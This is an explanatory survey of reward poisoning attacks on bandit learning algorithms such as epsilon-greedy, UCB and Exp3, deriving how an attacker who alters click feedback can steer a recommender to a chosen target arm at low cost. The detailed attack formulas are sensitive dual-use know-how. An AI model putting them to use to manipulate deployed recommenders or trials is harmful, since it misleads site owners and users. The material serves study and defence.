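# How an attacker who alters feedback can control what an exploring learner chooses

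## Learning by trial and error, and what its guarantees promised before 2018

Many computer systems learn by trial and error. The system picks one of several actions, observes a reward, and uses the rewards so far to choose its next action. It sees the results only of the actions it takes, so it has to try some that look poor to find out whether they are. In a reward poisoning attack, someone alters the rewards before they reach the learner so that it settles on an action it would otherwise reject. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, were the first to prove that a small amount of alteration is enough to do this against two popular learning rules.

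Before 2018, theorists had mostly asked how much reward a learner loses while it learns. By 2002 they had proved limits on this loss that held even when an opponent set every reward. Those theorems are correct, but they protect the learner against less than one might think. The bandit problem is the simplest setting in which to see why.

### The bandit problem

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ fixed actions and sees only the reward of the action it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. The learner is like a gambler deciding which of several machines with unknown payouts to play next, so the actions are called arms. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) recount in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Thompson came to the problem in 1933 from clinical trials, where a doctor must pick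 a treatment for the next patient while still unsure which is best. Robbins gave the problem its standard form in 1952.

The same problem later arose on websites at a large scale. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treated choosing articles for Yahoo's front page as a bandit problem and tested its method on a log of more than 33 million events. Each article is an arm. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so an article's expected reward is its click-through rate.

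Suppose a site of this kind has only a few articles. Each visitor is one round, in which the site shows an article and records whether the visitor clicks before the next visitor arrives. It gets no data on whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different article. The number of visitors, $T$, is the horizon. For now, suppose also that each article $i$ has a fixed but unknown click rate $\mu_i$, and that visitors click independently of one another.

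A learner exploits when it shows the article with the best record so far, and explores when it shows another to learn about it. A learner that only exploits can keep choosing a worse option indefinitely. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple case in which three arms pay off with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the learner starts with a guess of 0.5 for each. If it tries the worst arm first and gets two successes, it stays there, because the arm's average drifts down towards 0.7, which is still above the 0.5 the learner assumes for the two arms it has never tried.

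Regret measures what such mistakes and experiments cost. It is the reward lost compared with always playing the best fixed arm:

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{I_t}\right] = \sum_{i}\Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)].$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the highest click rate, $I_t$ is the article shown in round $t$, $\Delta_i=\mu^*-\mu_i$ is the gap between article $i$ and the best one, and $N_i(T)$ is the number of times the site shows article $i$ in $T$ rounds. The right-hand form is easier to use. If the best article has a click rate of 0.6 and another has 0.4, the site loses 0.2 clicks on average each time it shows the weaker one, so a learner with small regret must show it rarely.

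A low-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than $T$, so its loss per visitor shrinks towards zero. Such learners are also called "no-regret", which is a little misleading because the total loss usually keeps growing. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that for standard families of rewards the regret must grow at least logarithmically with $T$, so even an excellent learner must keep trying the weaker arms occasionally.

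### Three rules for choosing

The rules differ mainly in how they explore. An example from Russo and colleagues, applied here to the news site, shows the difference. Article 1 has had 600 clicks in 1,000 showings, article 2 has had 400 clicks in 1,000 showings, and article 3 has had 2 clicks in 5 showings. No real news site has click rates like these, but they keep the arithmetic simple. Article 2 is almost certainly worse than article 1, but five showings are too few to tell much about article 3.

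**Epsilon-greedy** picks a random arm with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the arm with the best average:

$$I_t=\begin{cases}\text{an arm drawn uniformly at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon,\\ \arg\max_i \hat\mu_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward of arm $i$ so far. The rule spends as much exploration on article 2, where there is hardly anything left to learn, as on article 3. With a constant $\varepsilon$ the regret grows in proportion to $T$, because a fixed share of visitors gets a random article for ever. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that letting $\varepsilon$ shrink like $1/t$ brings the growth down to logarithmic, provided the designer knows a lower limit on the gap between the best arm and the runner-up.

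**UCB**, short for upper confidence bound, adds to each average a bonus for being little tried. In UCB1, the version in the same paper, the learner first plays every arm once and then picks

$$I_t=\arg\max_i\left[\hat\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_i}}\right],$$

where $N_i$ is the number of times it has played arm $i$ so far. The bonus is the width of a confidence interval: for a given number of plays, the chance that an arm's true mean lies above average plus bonus is at most $t^{-4}$. In the example the bonus is 0.12 for each of the first two articles and 1.74 for the third, which gives totals of 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14. UCB therefore shows article 3 to the next visitor. If that article's average stayed at 0.4, UCB would go on showing it until it had had roughly 145 showings, and only then return to article 1.

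The rule explores much less after that. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved that UCB1 plays an arm with gap $\Delta$ at most $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ times on average, plus a constant below 5. For a gap of 0.2 and a million visitors, this is fewer than 2,800 showings.

**Thompson sampling** draws a plausible value for each arm from the learner's current beliefs and picks the highest. For clicks the beliefs take a convenient form, which *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) sets out in terms of successes $S_i$ and failures $F_i$:

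$$\theta_i\sim\mathrm{Beta}(S_i+1,\;F_i+1),\qquad I_t=\arg\max_i\theta_i.$$

The Beta distribution is a curve over values between 0 and 1. It starts flat, with every click rate equally plausible, and narrows into a bell-like shape as the counts grow. After each showing, the learner adds one to $S_i$ or $F_i$ for the article it showed. The learner picks each article with a probability equal to the chance, given the record, that the article is the best one.

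For the record above, the chance that each rule shows each article to the next visitor is as follows.

| Rule | Article 1 (600 of 1,000) | Article 2 (400 of 1,000) | Article 3 (2 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| UCB | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.82 | about 0 | 0.18 |

All three rules use the recorded number of clicks in their formulas without accounting for the possibility that some of those clicks are false.

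### Rewards set by an opponent

The logarithmic bounds assume that each arm has a fixed average reward. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Gambling in a rigged casino* (1995). In their version, an adversary with unlimited computing power can set each arm's reward in every round to any value between 0 and 1.

Every deterministic rule, including UCB, fails against an opponent who knows the rule. The opponent can work out which arm the learner will choose next and put a reward of 0 on it and 1 on all the others, so the learner earns nothing. With three arms, the rewards on the unchosen arms total $2T$ after $T$ rounds, so at least one arm has accumulated at least $2T/3$, and the regret is at least that large. The learner can avoid this by randomising its choices, because the opponent then cannot tell which arm to put the 0 on.

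The algorithm that does this is Exp3, the "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". In the simpler form that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave it, every arm starts with weight $w_i=1$, and each round has four steps:

1. Turn the weights into probabilities, $p_i=(1-\gamma)\,w_i/\sum_j w_j+\gamma/K$, where $\gamma$ is a small number chosen in advance.
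2. Draw an arm from these probabilities and observe its reward $x$.
3. Estimate the reward of the chosen arm as $\hat x=x/p_i$, and that of every other arm as 0.
4. Multiply the weight of each arm by $\exp(\gamma\hat x/K)$, using that arm's own estimate.

The division in step 3 corrects for the site showing some articles more often than others. If the site shows an article to one visitor in ten, a click on it counts as ten, so the estimate for every article, shown or not, is right on average. The term $\gamma/K$ in step 1 makes the learner explore by guaranteeing each arm a minimum share of the rounds. Without it, the learner might drop an arm after a few poor rewards and miss good rewards that came later.

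When the horizon is known in advance, the expected regret of Exp3 is at most $2.63\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, whatever rewards the opponent assigns. With three articles and a million visitors, this bound is about 4,800 clicks, or less than half a percent of the rounds. The 1995 version had a weaker bound, of order $T^{2/3}$. Auer and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{KT}$, so Exp3's bound is close to the best possible. A variant called Exp3.P extends the result to opponents who react to the learner's moves. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) restates its guarantee as regret of order $\sqrt{TK\log(K/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

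This can easily be read as safety against manipulation, because the abstract of the 2002 paper describes an adversary with "complete control over the payoffs", and someone who tampers with a few clicks has far less control. Algorithm designers also treated Exp3 as a fallback for when data looked wrong. *The best of both worlds* (2012), for example, describes a learner that starts by assuming fixed averages, runs statistical checks on the rewards as they arrive, and switches to a version of Exp3 once a check fails.

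Still, Auer and colleagues had in mind settings where nobody falsifies the feedback. They were motivated by the problem of routing data packets through a network, where transmission costs follow no stable distribution, and they applied their result to repeated play of an unknown game.

### What the guarantee leaves out

In the older theory, an adversary can set the rewards, much as the owner of a rigged casino sets the payouts, but the learner actually receives the reward it observes. Jun and colleagues point out that this reward is still real, so the learner has every reason to maximise it. On a tampered news site, the owner cares about the actual clicks, but the learner sees an altered record of them, and the regret bound applies to that record.

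Suppose a site has two articles with true click rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and someone deletes half of the clicks on the first before they reach the learner. The recorded rates are now 0.3 and 0.4. If Exp3 runs for a million visitors, its bound allows a regret of about 3,100 recorded clicks. Each showing of the first article adds 0.1 to that regret, so on average the learner can show the better article at most about 31,000 times and must show the worse one to everybody else. The owner loses more than 190,000 real clicks, while the regret computed from the record stays within the bound. The guarantee therefore helps the person deleting the clicks, because it forces the learner towards whichever article looks best in the false record.

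*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) states this formally. A learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose, so if someone replaces the rewards according to a table fixed in advance, the learner is in exactly the same position as if the table held the true rewards. The standard guarantee still holds, but it applies to the rewards in the table.

A different gap, known from the older literature, concerns opponents who react to the learner. An oblivious opponent fixes all rewards before play begins, while an adaptive one adjusts them to the learner's past choices. Regret compares the learner's earnings with the sum of the rewards assigned to the best single arm. But if the learner had played that arm throughout, an adaptive opponent would have set different rewards. The 1995 paper called its own definition "a bit strange" in this case.

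Suppose two arms both give a reward of 0 in the first round. If the learner starts with the left arm, both arms give 1 in every later round, and if it starts with the right arm, both give 0 forever. A learner that starts with the right arm misses every reward it could have had, but its regret is zero because the recorded rewards for both arms are 0 in every round.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed measuring "policy regret" instead, which compares the learner's earnings with what it would have earned by playing one arm from the start, with the opponent reacting to that choice. In the example, policy regret is $T-1$. They proved that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against an opponent with unlimited memory, but that a learner can do so when the opponent remembers only a bounded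 number of past rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) repeats the criticism that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation once the adversary adapts. Policy regret fixes the comparison but does not correct for false records, since it also adds up the rewards that reach the learner.

Regret theory covers the worst case, so it assumes an adversary who tries to make regret large. Few people with a reason to tamper have that aim. Ma and Zhou give the example of two products that both draw the highest possible click rate. A fair recommender would show each of them half of the time, but the seller of the first wants it shown always. If he succeeds, the recommender loses no clicks and its regret is zero, so a bound on regret does not rule out his attack. They also construct a case in which a learner can choose the worse of two arms in all $T$ rounds with a regret of only $\sqrt{T}$.

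### The attacker between the world and the learner

Jun and colleagues gave this kind of adversary a definite place. The world produces rewards, the learner chooses arms, and the attacker sits between them. A round then runs as follows:

1. The learner chooses an arm $I_t$.
2. The world generates the true reward $r_t^0$.
3. The attacker sees the arm and the reward, decides on an alteration $\alpha_t$, and passes on $r_t=r_t^0-\alpha_t$. If he wants to leave the round alone, he sets $\alpha_t=0$.
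4. The learner updates its record with $r_t$, unaware that anyone has touched it.

The attacker cannot choose the arm. All his influence runs through what the learner concludes from earlier rewards.

An attacker could alter the feedback on a large website in several ways. Jun and colleagues point out that separate modules often choose the article, collect the click and update the selection rule. An intruder can interfere when the system matches clicks to the articles it showed, or when it sends the matched data on. Ma and Zhou add that outsiders can alter feedback without breaking into the website. Customers can write fake product reviews, criminals can use malware to generate clicks, and a seller can shift the feedback through genuine purchases by handing out coupons for his own product.

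This attacker wants the learner to choose one particular arm, called the target arm, which may well be a poor one. Jun and colleagues mention other aims, such as keeping an article from ever being shown or raising the learner's regret, but most later work is about making the learner choose a target arm.

He also wants to get there cheaply. The attack cost is the total size of the alterations,

$$C_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\alpha_t|.$$

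On a site that records only clicks and non-clicks, each forged or deleted click adds 1 to the attack cost, so the total is the number of false records. Where rewards can take any value, alterations vary in size, so their total size can differ from their number. The definition counts only alterations to the reward of the arm the learner chose. In some work on defences, the attacker instead prepares alterations for all arms before the learner chooses, and the cost for each round is the size of the largest one, whichever arm the learner then picks. Costs under the two conventions are not directly comparable.

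An attack is successful when the learner picks the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds and the attack's cost is also vanishingly small relative to the number of rounds. In symbols, the learner chooses the target $T-o(T)$ times and $C_T=o(T)$, where $o(T)$ is any quantity that becomes negligible relative to $T$ as $T$ grows. For example, a cost of $\sqrt{T}$ qualifies because it is 1,000 for a million visitors and 10,000 for a hundred million, so the share falls from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent. Without the limit on cost, an attacker could make any article look best by rewriting every record. Because the definition concerns long runs, a successful attack can still need many false clicks in the first few thousand rounds.

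Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. In the 2018 attack, the attacker knows which rule the learner follows but not the true averages of the arms. Ma and Zhou's attacker knows neither the rule nor the averages, only how fast the learner's regret grows.

In an online attack, the attacker works round by round, as in the four steps above. He must decide how to alter each reward as it arrives, without knowing what later visitors will do, and which arm the next reward comes from depends on the learner's exploration. In an offline attack, he gains access to a stored log of articles shown and clicks received, and edits it before the learner trains on it. He can read the whole log before changing any of it. This kind of attack is possible wherever a site collects clicks for a while and updates its selection rule in batches.

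## 2018: the first attacks on exploring learners

Jun and colleagues designed one attack against epsilon-greedy and another against UCB, and proved that both can work with alterations whose total size grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They had in mind, for example, an attacker who makes a news site show chosen articles to readers with particular political views, or one who steers most patients in a clinical trial towards one treatment.

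Both attacks imitate a simpler one, which needs more knowledge than a real attacker would have.

### An attacker who knows the averages

Number the arms so that the target is arm $K$, and suppose that at least one other arm has a higher true average. The attacker knows all the averages $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$. He picks a small positive number $\eta$ and, whenever the learner plays another arm $i$, subtracts

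$$\alpha_t=\max(\mu_i-\mu_K+\eta,\;0)$$

from the reward. When the learner plays the target, he does nothing. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack.

The rewards of arm $i$ still vary from round to round, but their average is now at most $\mu_K-\eta$. In this altered problem the target is the best arm. The learner's regret guarantee applies to the rewards it receives, as on the tampered news site, so each play of another arm counts as a loss of at least $\eta$. If the guarantee keeps regret below $C\ln T$, where $C$ is some constant, then

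$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)]\le C\ln T,$$

so on average the learner plays arm $i$ at most $(C/\eta)\ln T$ times. All the other rounds go to the target.

The attacker alters feedback only when the learner plays an arm other than the target, arm $K$. Let $g_i=\max(\mu_i-\mu_K,0)$ be arm $i$'s true lead over the target. Each alteration is then at most $g_i+\eta$, and the expected total alteration is of order $\sum_{i<K}(g_i+\eta)\ln T$. A learner that quickly drops poor arms can be controlled with little alteration, because it soon stops playing the arms whose feedback the attacker has to alter.

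Long before these attacks, engineers altered rewards to help learners, for instance by encouraging them to explore. In this practice, called reward shaping, they design the changes so that the best course of action stays the same. The oracle attack also alters rewards, but it does so to change which action is best.

### Why the attacker lowers the rivals

The attacker could produce the same ranking by raising the target's rewards above all the others. But a successful attack makes the learner play the target in nearly every round, so he would have to alter the reward in nearly every round, and the total change he makes to the rewards would grow in proportion to $T$.

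An attacker who raises the target's rewards cannot stop once the target leads, because the learner keeps playing it and each unaltered reward pulls its average back towards the true value. Lowering a rival's rewards has a more lasting effect, because the learner updates an arm's average only when it plays that arm. Once the learner turns away from the rival, the false average stays in place without further alterations. Whenever exploration brings the learner back, an unaltered reward would start to correct the rival's average, so the attacker may have to lower that reward too. The amount of exploration therefore limits how many alterations the attacker needs.

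Jun and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations with two arms, a better arm with an average reward of 1 and a target arm with an average reward of 0. Over 10,000 rounds, the total change to the rewards grew logarithmically when the attacker lowered the better arm's rewards, while it would have grown linearly if the attacker had raised the target's.

This reasoning assumes that the attacker can alter rewards by any amount for as long as the learner runs. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can only plant fake records before the learner starts, with rewards inside the valid range. They proved that when the target's true average is near the bottom of that range, the attacks on UCB that need the least manipulation must use a substantial share of it to raise the target's observed average.

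### Attacking epsilon-greedy without knowing the averages

A real attacker does not know how far the other arms' average rewards exceed the target's. He could guess, and subtract the same amount $A$ from every reward the other arms give. This works only if $A$ exceeds the largest gap. Suppose the better arm averages 1 and the target averages 0. Subtracting 1.2 lowers the better arm's average to −0.2, so the learner moves to the target. Subtracting 0.8 leaves it at 0.2, so the learner stays with the better arm and the attacker keeps subtracting 0.8 in almost every round. If he picks a very large $A$ to be safe, he changes rewards far more than necessary whenever the true gaps are small.

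The 2018 attack replaces the guess with a running comparison. The attacker sees every true reward and remembers what he has altered, so he can keep the same averages as the learner. Suppose the learner first plays each arm once, beginning with the target, and after that explores in round $t$ with probability $\varepsilon_t$. Whenever it plays another arm $i$, the attacker alters the reward just enough to keep

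$$\hat\mu_i(t)\le\hat\mu_K(t)-2\beta(N_K(t)).$$

Here $\hat\mu_i(t)$ and $\hat\mu_K(t)$ are the averages in the learner's record after round $t$, and $N_K(t)$ is the number of times it has played the target. The function $\beta$ is an allowance for chance:

$$\beta(N)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\ln\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta}}.$$

The number $\sigma$ measures how noisy the rewards are; for normally distributed rewards it is the standard deviation. The attacker chooses $\delta$, a small acceptable probability of failure. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average of an arm's true rewards over $N$ plays stays within $\beta(N)$ of that arm's mean reward, for every arm and every $N$ at once. The bound $\beta(N)$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt N$.

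The size of each alteration follows from the condition. Let $c_t=\hat\mu_K(t)-2\beta(N_K(t))$ be the ceiling for arm $i$'s average, and let $Q$ be the sum of the rewards that the learner has recorded for arm $i$ before this round. If the attacker subtracts $\alpha_t$ from the true reward $r_t^0$, the new average is $(Q+r_t^0-\alpha_t)/N_i(t)$. Setting this equal to the ceiling and solving gives

$$\alpha_t=\max\bigl(Q+r_t^0-N_i(t)\,c_t,\;0\bigr).$$

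Suppose the learner has recorded four rewards for the arm with a sum of 1.0, the fifth true reward is 0.9, and the ceiling on the average is 0.3. The five rewards may add up to at most 1.5. The true reward would bring the sum to 1.9, so the attacker subtracts 0.4 and passes on 0.5. If the earlier sum had been 0.5, the new total would have been 1.4, and the attacker would have left the reward unchanged.

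The target has to stay ahead between alterations too. Its average keeps moving as the learner plays it, while the average of arm $i$ stands still. The attacker might have set his ceiling at a moment when the target had been lucky, and the target's average might then fall. The factor of 2 in the condition guards against this. Let $t'$ be the last round in which the learner played arm $i$, and $t$ any later round before it plays that arm again. As long as all the averages of true rewards stay within their allowances,

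$$\hat\mu_K(t)>\mu_K-\beta(N_K(t))\ge\mu_K-\beta(N_K(t'))>\hat\mu_K(t')-2\beta(N_K(t'))\ge\hat\mu_i(t').$$

The first and third steps hold because the attacker never alters the target's rewards, so its recorded average is the average of its true rewards. The second holds because $\beta$ shrinks as the number of plays grows. The last is the condition the attacker enforced in round $t'$. The target therefore has the highest recorded average in every exploitation round, so the learner picks it. The attacker cannot achieve more than this, because it cannot influence which arm the learner draws when exploring.

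To find the cost, note that the learner's recorded sum for arm $i$ is the true sum minus all the alterations. Just after an alteration, their total for that arm therefore equals

$$N_i(t)\bigl(\hat\mu_i^0(t)-\hat\mu_K(t)+2\beta(N_K(t))\bigr)<N_i(t)\bigl(g_i+\beta(N_i(t))+3\beta(N_K(t))\bigr),$$

where $\hat\mu_i^0(t)$ is the average of the arm's true rewards. Per play, the attacker pays about the arm's true lead plus an allowance for noise that shrinks with time.

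The number of plays comes entirely from exploration. The learner draws arm $i$ about $\sum_t\varepsilon_t/K$ times, and for a schedule of the form $\varepsilon_t=cK/t$, the kind Auer and colleagues had analysed, this is about $c\ln T$. The attack cost is then at most of order

$$\Bigl(\sum_{i<K}g_i\Bigr)\ln T+\sigma K\sqrt{\ln T},$$

apart from factors that grow like $\ln\ln T$. In the long run the first term dominates. It has the same dependence on the leads and on $T$ as the oracle's cost, so not knowing the averages costs the attacker relatively little. He does not need to know the exploration schedule either, since it does not appear in the formula for his alterations. It does determine how often he has to act. If the learner explored with a constant probability, both the number of exploratory plays and the bound on the attack cost would grow in proportion to $T$.

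### A worked example

Take two arms with true averages of 0.6 and 0.5, the second being the target. The learner explores with probability $\min(1,2/t)$ and runs for 100,000 rounds. If the target leads in every exploitation round, the learner plays the better arm only when it explores and happens to draw it, which on average it does

$$\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{100{,}000}\min\left(1,\frac2t\right)\approx 11.6$$

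times. An oracle attacker who takes 0.2 off each of those rewards, so that the better arm seems to average 0.4, pays about 2.3 in total. The learner gives up 0.1 in nearly every round and loses about 10,000. Had the attacker raised the target by 0.2 instead, he would have paid almost 20,000.

In the altered record, the learner seems to be doing very well. It played an arm that looks 0.1 worse than the target about 12 times, so its recorded regret is about 1.2. Without an attack, a learner that always exploited the better arm would have the same regret. A run ten times as long would add about 0.5 to the attack cost and raise the learner's loss to about 100,000.

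The learner in this example explores very little. Cesa-Bianchi's slides *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* give the schedule for which he, Auer and Fischer proved their regret bound. The exploration probability is $12/(d^2t)$, where $d$ is at most the gap between the best arm and the runner-up. For a gap of 0.1 this is $1{,}200/t$, so the learner explores in every one of the first 1,200 rounds and plays the better arm about 3,250 times in total. The attacker changes the reward by 0.2 on each of those plays, for a total of about 650. This is nearly 300 times as much as before, but still less than one percent of the number of rounds, and the learner still loses about 9,700.

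An attacker who has to estimate the averages also makes larger alterations out of caution, mainly in the early rounds. Suppose the rewards are clicks, for which the theory allows $\sigma=1/2$, and the attacker accepts a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.025. When the learner has played the target once, the attacker's allowance $2\beta(1)$ is 3.3. His first alteration averages 3.4, which is more than all the oracle's alterations combined, which total 2.3. The allowance falls to 0.2 once the learner has played the target 1,000 times and to about 0.02 after 100,000 plays.

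### Attacking UCB

Leading in the averages is not enough against UCB, because the bonus of a neglected arm grows until the learner tries the arm again. Jun and colleagues use a version of UCB for rewards with noise of size $\sigma$, which picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i(t-1)+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_i(t-1)}}.$$

The attacker leaves the first $K$ rounds alone, while the learner plays every arm once. After that, whenever it plays another arm $i$, he makes the smallest alteration that gives

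$$\hat\mu_i(t)\le\hat\mu_K(t-1)-2\beta(N_K(t-1))-m.$$

The attacker chooses the margin $m$. The term with $\beta$ again allows for later changes in the target's average, so that average stays at least $m$ above arm $i$'s until the learner next pulls arm $i$.

The learner returns to arm $i$ only when the arm's bonus makes up for this lead. If it does so in round $t$, after $n$ earlier plays of the arm, then

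$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}}\ge m+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_K(t-1)}}>m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n<\frac{9\sigma^2}{m^2}\ln t.$$

Over the whole run, the learner plays each of the other arms at most $2+(9\sigma^2/m^2)\ln T$ times. The waits between plays soon become very long. For example, with $m=3\sigma$, if the learner has played an arm $n$ times and the attacker altered the feedback from the last play, the learner won't play that arm again until at least round $e^n$, which for ten plays is beyond round 22,000.

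With a larger margin, each alteration is bigger but the learner returns less often. The proven upper bound on the total size of the alterations accounts for both effects. The table gives its values for two arms, ten million rounds, noise of 0.1, a true lead of 0.1 for the better arm and a failure probability of 5 percent.

| Margin $m$ | Most plays of the better arm | Upper bound on attack cost |
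|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 147 | 56 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 11 |

At first, a larger margin reduces the total alteration, because the drop in the number of plays far outweighs the increase in each alteration. Once the bound on the number of plays is close to 2, it can barely fall further, so a larger margin only increases the total.

If the margin is of order $\sigma$, the attack cost is of order $\sum_{i<K}g_i\ln T+\sigma K\ln T$. This is slightly worse than for epsilon-greedy, where the noise term grows only with $\sqrt{\ln T}$. An attacker who knows the horizon $T$ in advance can lower the cost by choosing a margin of order $\sigma\sqrt{\ln T}$. The number of times the learner returns to each rival then stops growing with $T$, and the cost is of order $K\sigma\sqrt{\ln T}$ for long runs. The true leads add an amount to this cost that does not grow with $T$.

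Jun and colleagues remark that this attack, tailored to UCB, can beat the oracle attack. That holds when the oracle attacker keeps his margin $\eta$ fixed. Their appendix also lets $\eta$ grow with $\sqrt{\ln T}$, and the total change the oracle attacker makes to UCB's rewards then falls to order $K\sqrt{\ln T}$ as well. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from the larger margin, and the tailoring matters because it lets an attacker achieve it without knowing the arms' average rewards. Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker could do as well without knowing the horizon $T$. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, found an attack that does, with a total change to the rewards that grows like $\sqrt{\ln T}$.

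### The simulations

Jun and colleagues tested both attacks on simulated problems with two arms and normally distributed rewards, always targeting the worse arm. For epsilon-greedy, the exploration probability in round $t$ was $1/t$. When the better arm's mean reward was 0.1 higher and the noise was 0.1, the learner chose the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in only 6 without it. In both cases the learner settled on the arm that looked better, and the attack had reversed which arm that was.

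They also ran 1,000 trials of 100,000 rounds each to measure how much the attacker had to alter the rewards in total. This total grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, and faster when the better arm had a larger lead. Noisier rewards increased the total, but this effect faded in longer runs, as the formula predicts.

For UCB there were 100 trials of ten million rounds. In the reported run, the learner chose the target in all but 2 rounds under attack, compared with only 156 rounds without it. The attacker never alters the reward from the first play of the better arm, which must be one of those 2 rounds, so he altered at most one reward. The curves showing the total change to rewards have the same shape, with a large jump near the beginning and slow growth afterwards. The first alteration lowers the better arm's average so much that its exploration bonus takes a very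 long time to make up the difference. Within the range of margins tested, larger margins reduced the total change the attacker had to make.

These results support the theory under its own assumptions. The simulated rewards were normally distributed and could take any value, so the results show little about how the attack would work on a site that records clicks.

### What the attack assumes

The most important assumption is that the attacker can alter a reward by any amount. In the click example above, his first alteration has to put the other article's recorded average 3.3 below the target's. The target's average after one showing is either 0 or 1, so he would have to report a reward of about −3.3 or −2.3 for the other article. A site that records a click as 1 and anything else as 0 would never record such a value itself, so an operator who looked at the data would notice it. If the target's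 average settles near 0.5, the attacker has to keep the other article's recorded average below zero until the learner has shown the target about 120 times. The attack cost does not reflect this problem because it only adds up the sizes of the alterations.

Jun and colleagues acknowledge that rewards that are bounded or take only a few possible values need a new analysis, which others have since supplied. A reviewer of their paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asked why the attacker should be able to change rewards arbitrarily. The reviewer also wanted to see the attack matched to a real setting, but the paper includes no test on a real system.

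The attacker needs to know the noise level $\sigma$ as well as the learner's rule. If he underestimates the noise, his allowance $\beta$ may be too small, and the target can lose its lead. The results on total alteration are upper bounds, so an attack that alters less might exist. Jun and colleagues called for lower bounds, and Zuo proved the first one. In the published version, Jun and colleagues also propose treating the attack as an optimal control problem. The attacker would minimize a sum that includes, for each round, the squared size of his alteration and a fixed penalty if the learner picks an arm other than the target. He could then accept losing a few rounds in exchange for smaller alterations, which their two attacks do not attempt systematically.

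They offer no defence. In the same year Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme designed a bandit algorithm that withstands a limited amount of alteration, but their attacker must prepare his alterations before he sees the learner's choice. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, attribute the opposite results to this difference. An attacker who has seen the choice can leave the target's feedback unchanged and alter only the feedback from rivals that the learner actually plays.

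The proofs for an attacker who does not know the true averages cover only epsilon-greedy and one form of UCB. Jun and colleagues left for future work both Thompson sampling and learners that use information about each visitor. The same NeurIPS reviewer asked whether a learner could defend itself by switching to another algorithm, and whether any result for the attacker would hold for every learning rule. The oracle attack works against any learner with logarithmic regret, which suggested that switching would not help, but it requires an attacker who knows the true averages.

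## 2019 to 2023: one attack for every low-regret learner

The NeurIPS reviewer had asked whether a learner could defend itself by switching to another algorithm. Within a year, Liu and Shroff answered with an attack that requires no knowledge of the learner's algorithm or the arms' true averages. They ran the same attack against epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling. In 2023 Ma and Zhou extended the idea to learners such as Exp3, which were designed for rewards set by an opponent. Both attacks rely on the learner's regret guarantee, as the oracle attack did.

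### Estimating the leads while the learner runs

The oracle attacker of 2018 subtracts each rival's true lead over the target, plus a margin. Liu and Shroff's attacker does not know the leads, but he sees every true reward before he alters it. He can therefore keep the average $\hat\mu_i^0(t)$ of arm $i$'s true rewards, together with a confidence interval that reaches $\beta(N_i(t))$ to either side, where $\beta$ is the allowance for chance from the 2018 attacks. When the learner plays a rival $i$, he subtracts the largest lead that the two intervals allow:

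$$\alpha_t=\max\bigl(\hat\mu_i^0(t)-\hat\mu_K^0(t)+\beta(N_i(t))+\beta(N_K(t)),\;0\bigr).$$

When the learner plays the target, he does nothing. Liu and Shroff call this the adaptive attack by constant estimation, or ACE.

Suppose the learner has played a rival and the target ten times each, and their true rewards average 0.6 and 0.4. With two arms, clicks as rewards and a failure probability of 0.025, each allowance is 0.71, so the attacker subtracts 1.63. After 1,000 plays of each arm with the same averages, each allowance is 0.10 and the attacker subtracts 0.40.

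ACE makes the target look like the best arm, and the learner finds it by whatever method it uses. The attack therefore does not depend on how the learner chooses, unlike the 2018 attacks, which were tailored to epsilon-greedy and UCB.

The theorem assumes that the learner's regret is of order $\ln T$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the learner plays the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and the attack cost is at most of order

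$$\sum_{i<K}\bigl(g_i+4\beta(1)\bigr)\ln T,$$

where $g_i$ is again arm $i$'s true lead. This is the oracle's cost plus a charge for ignorance.

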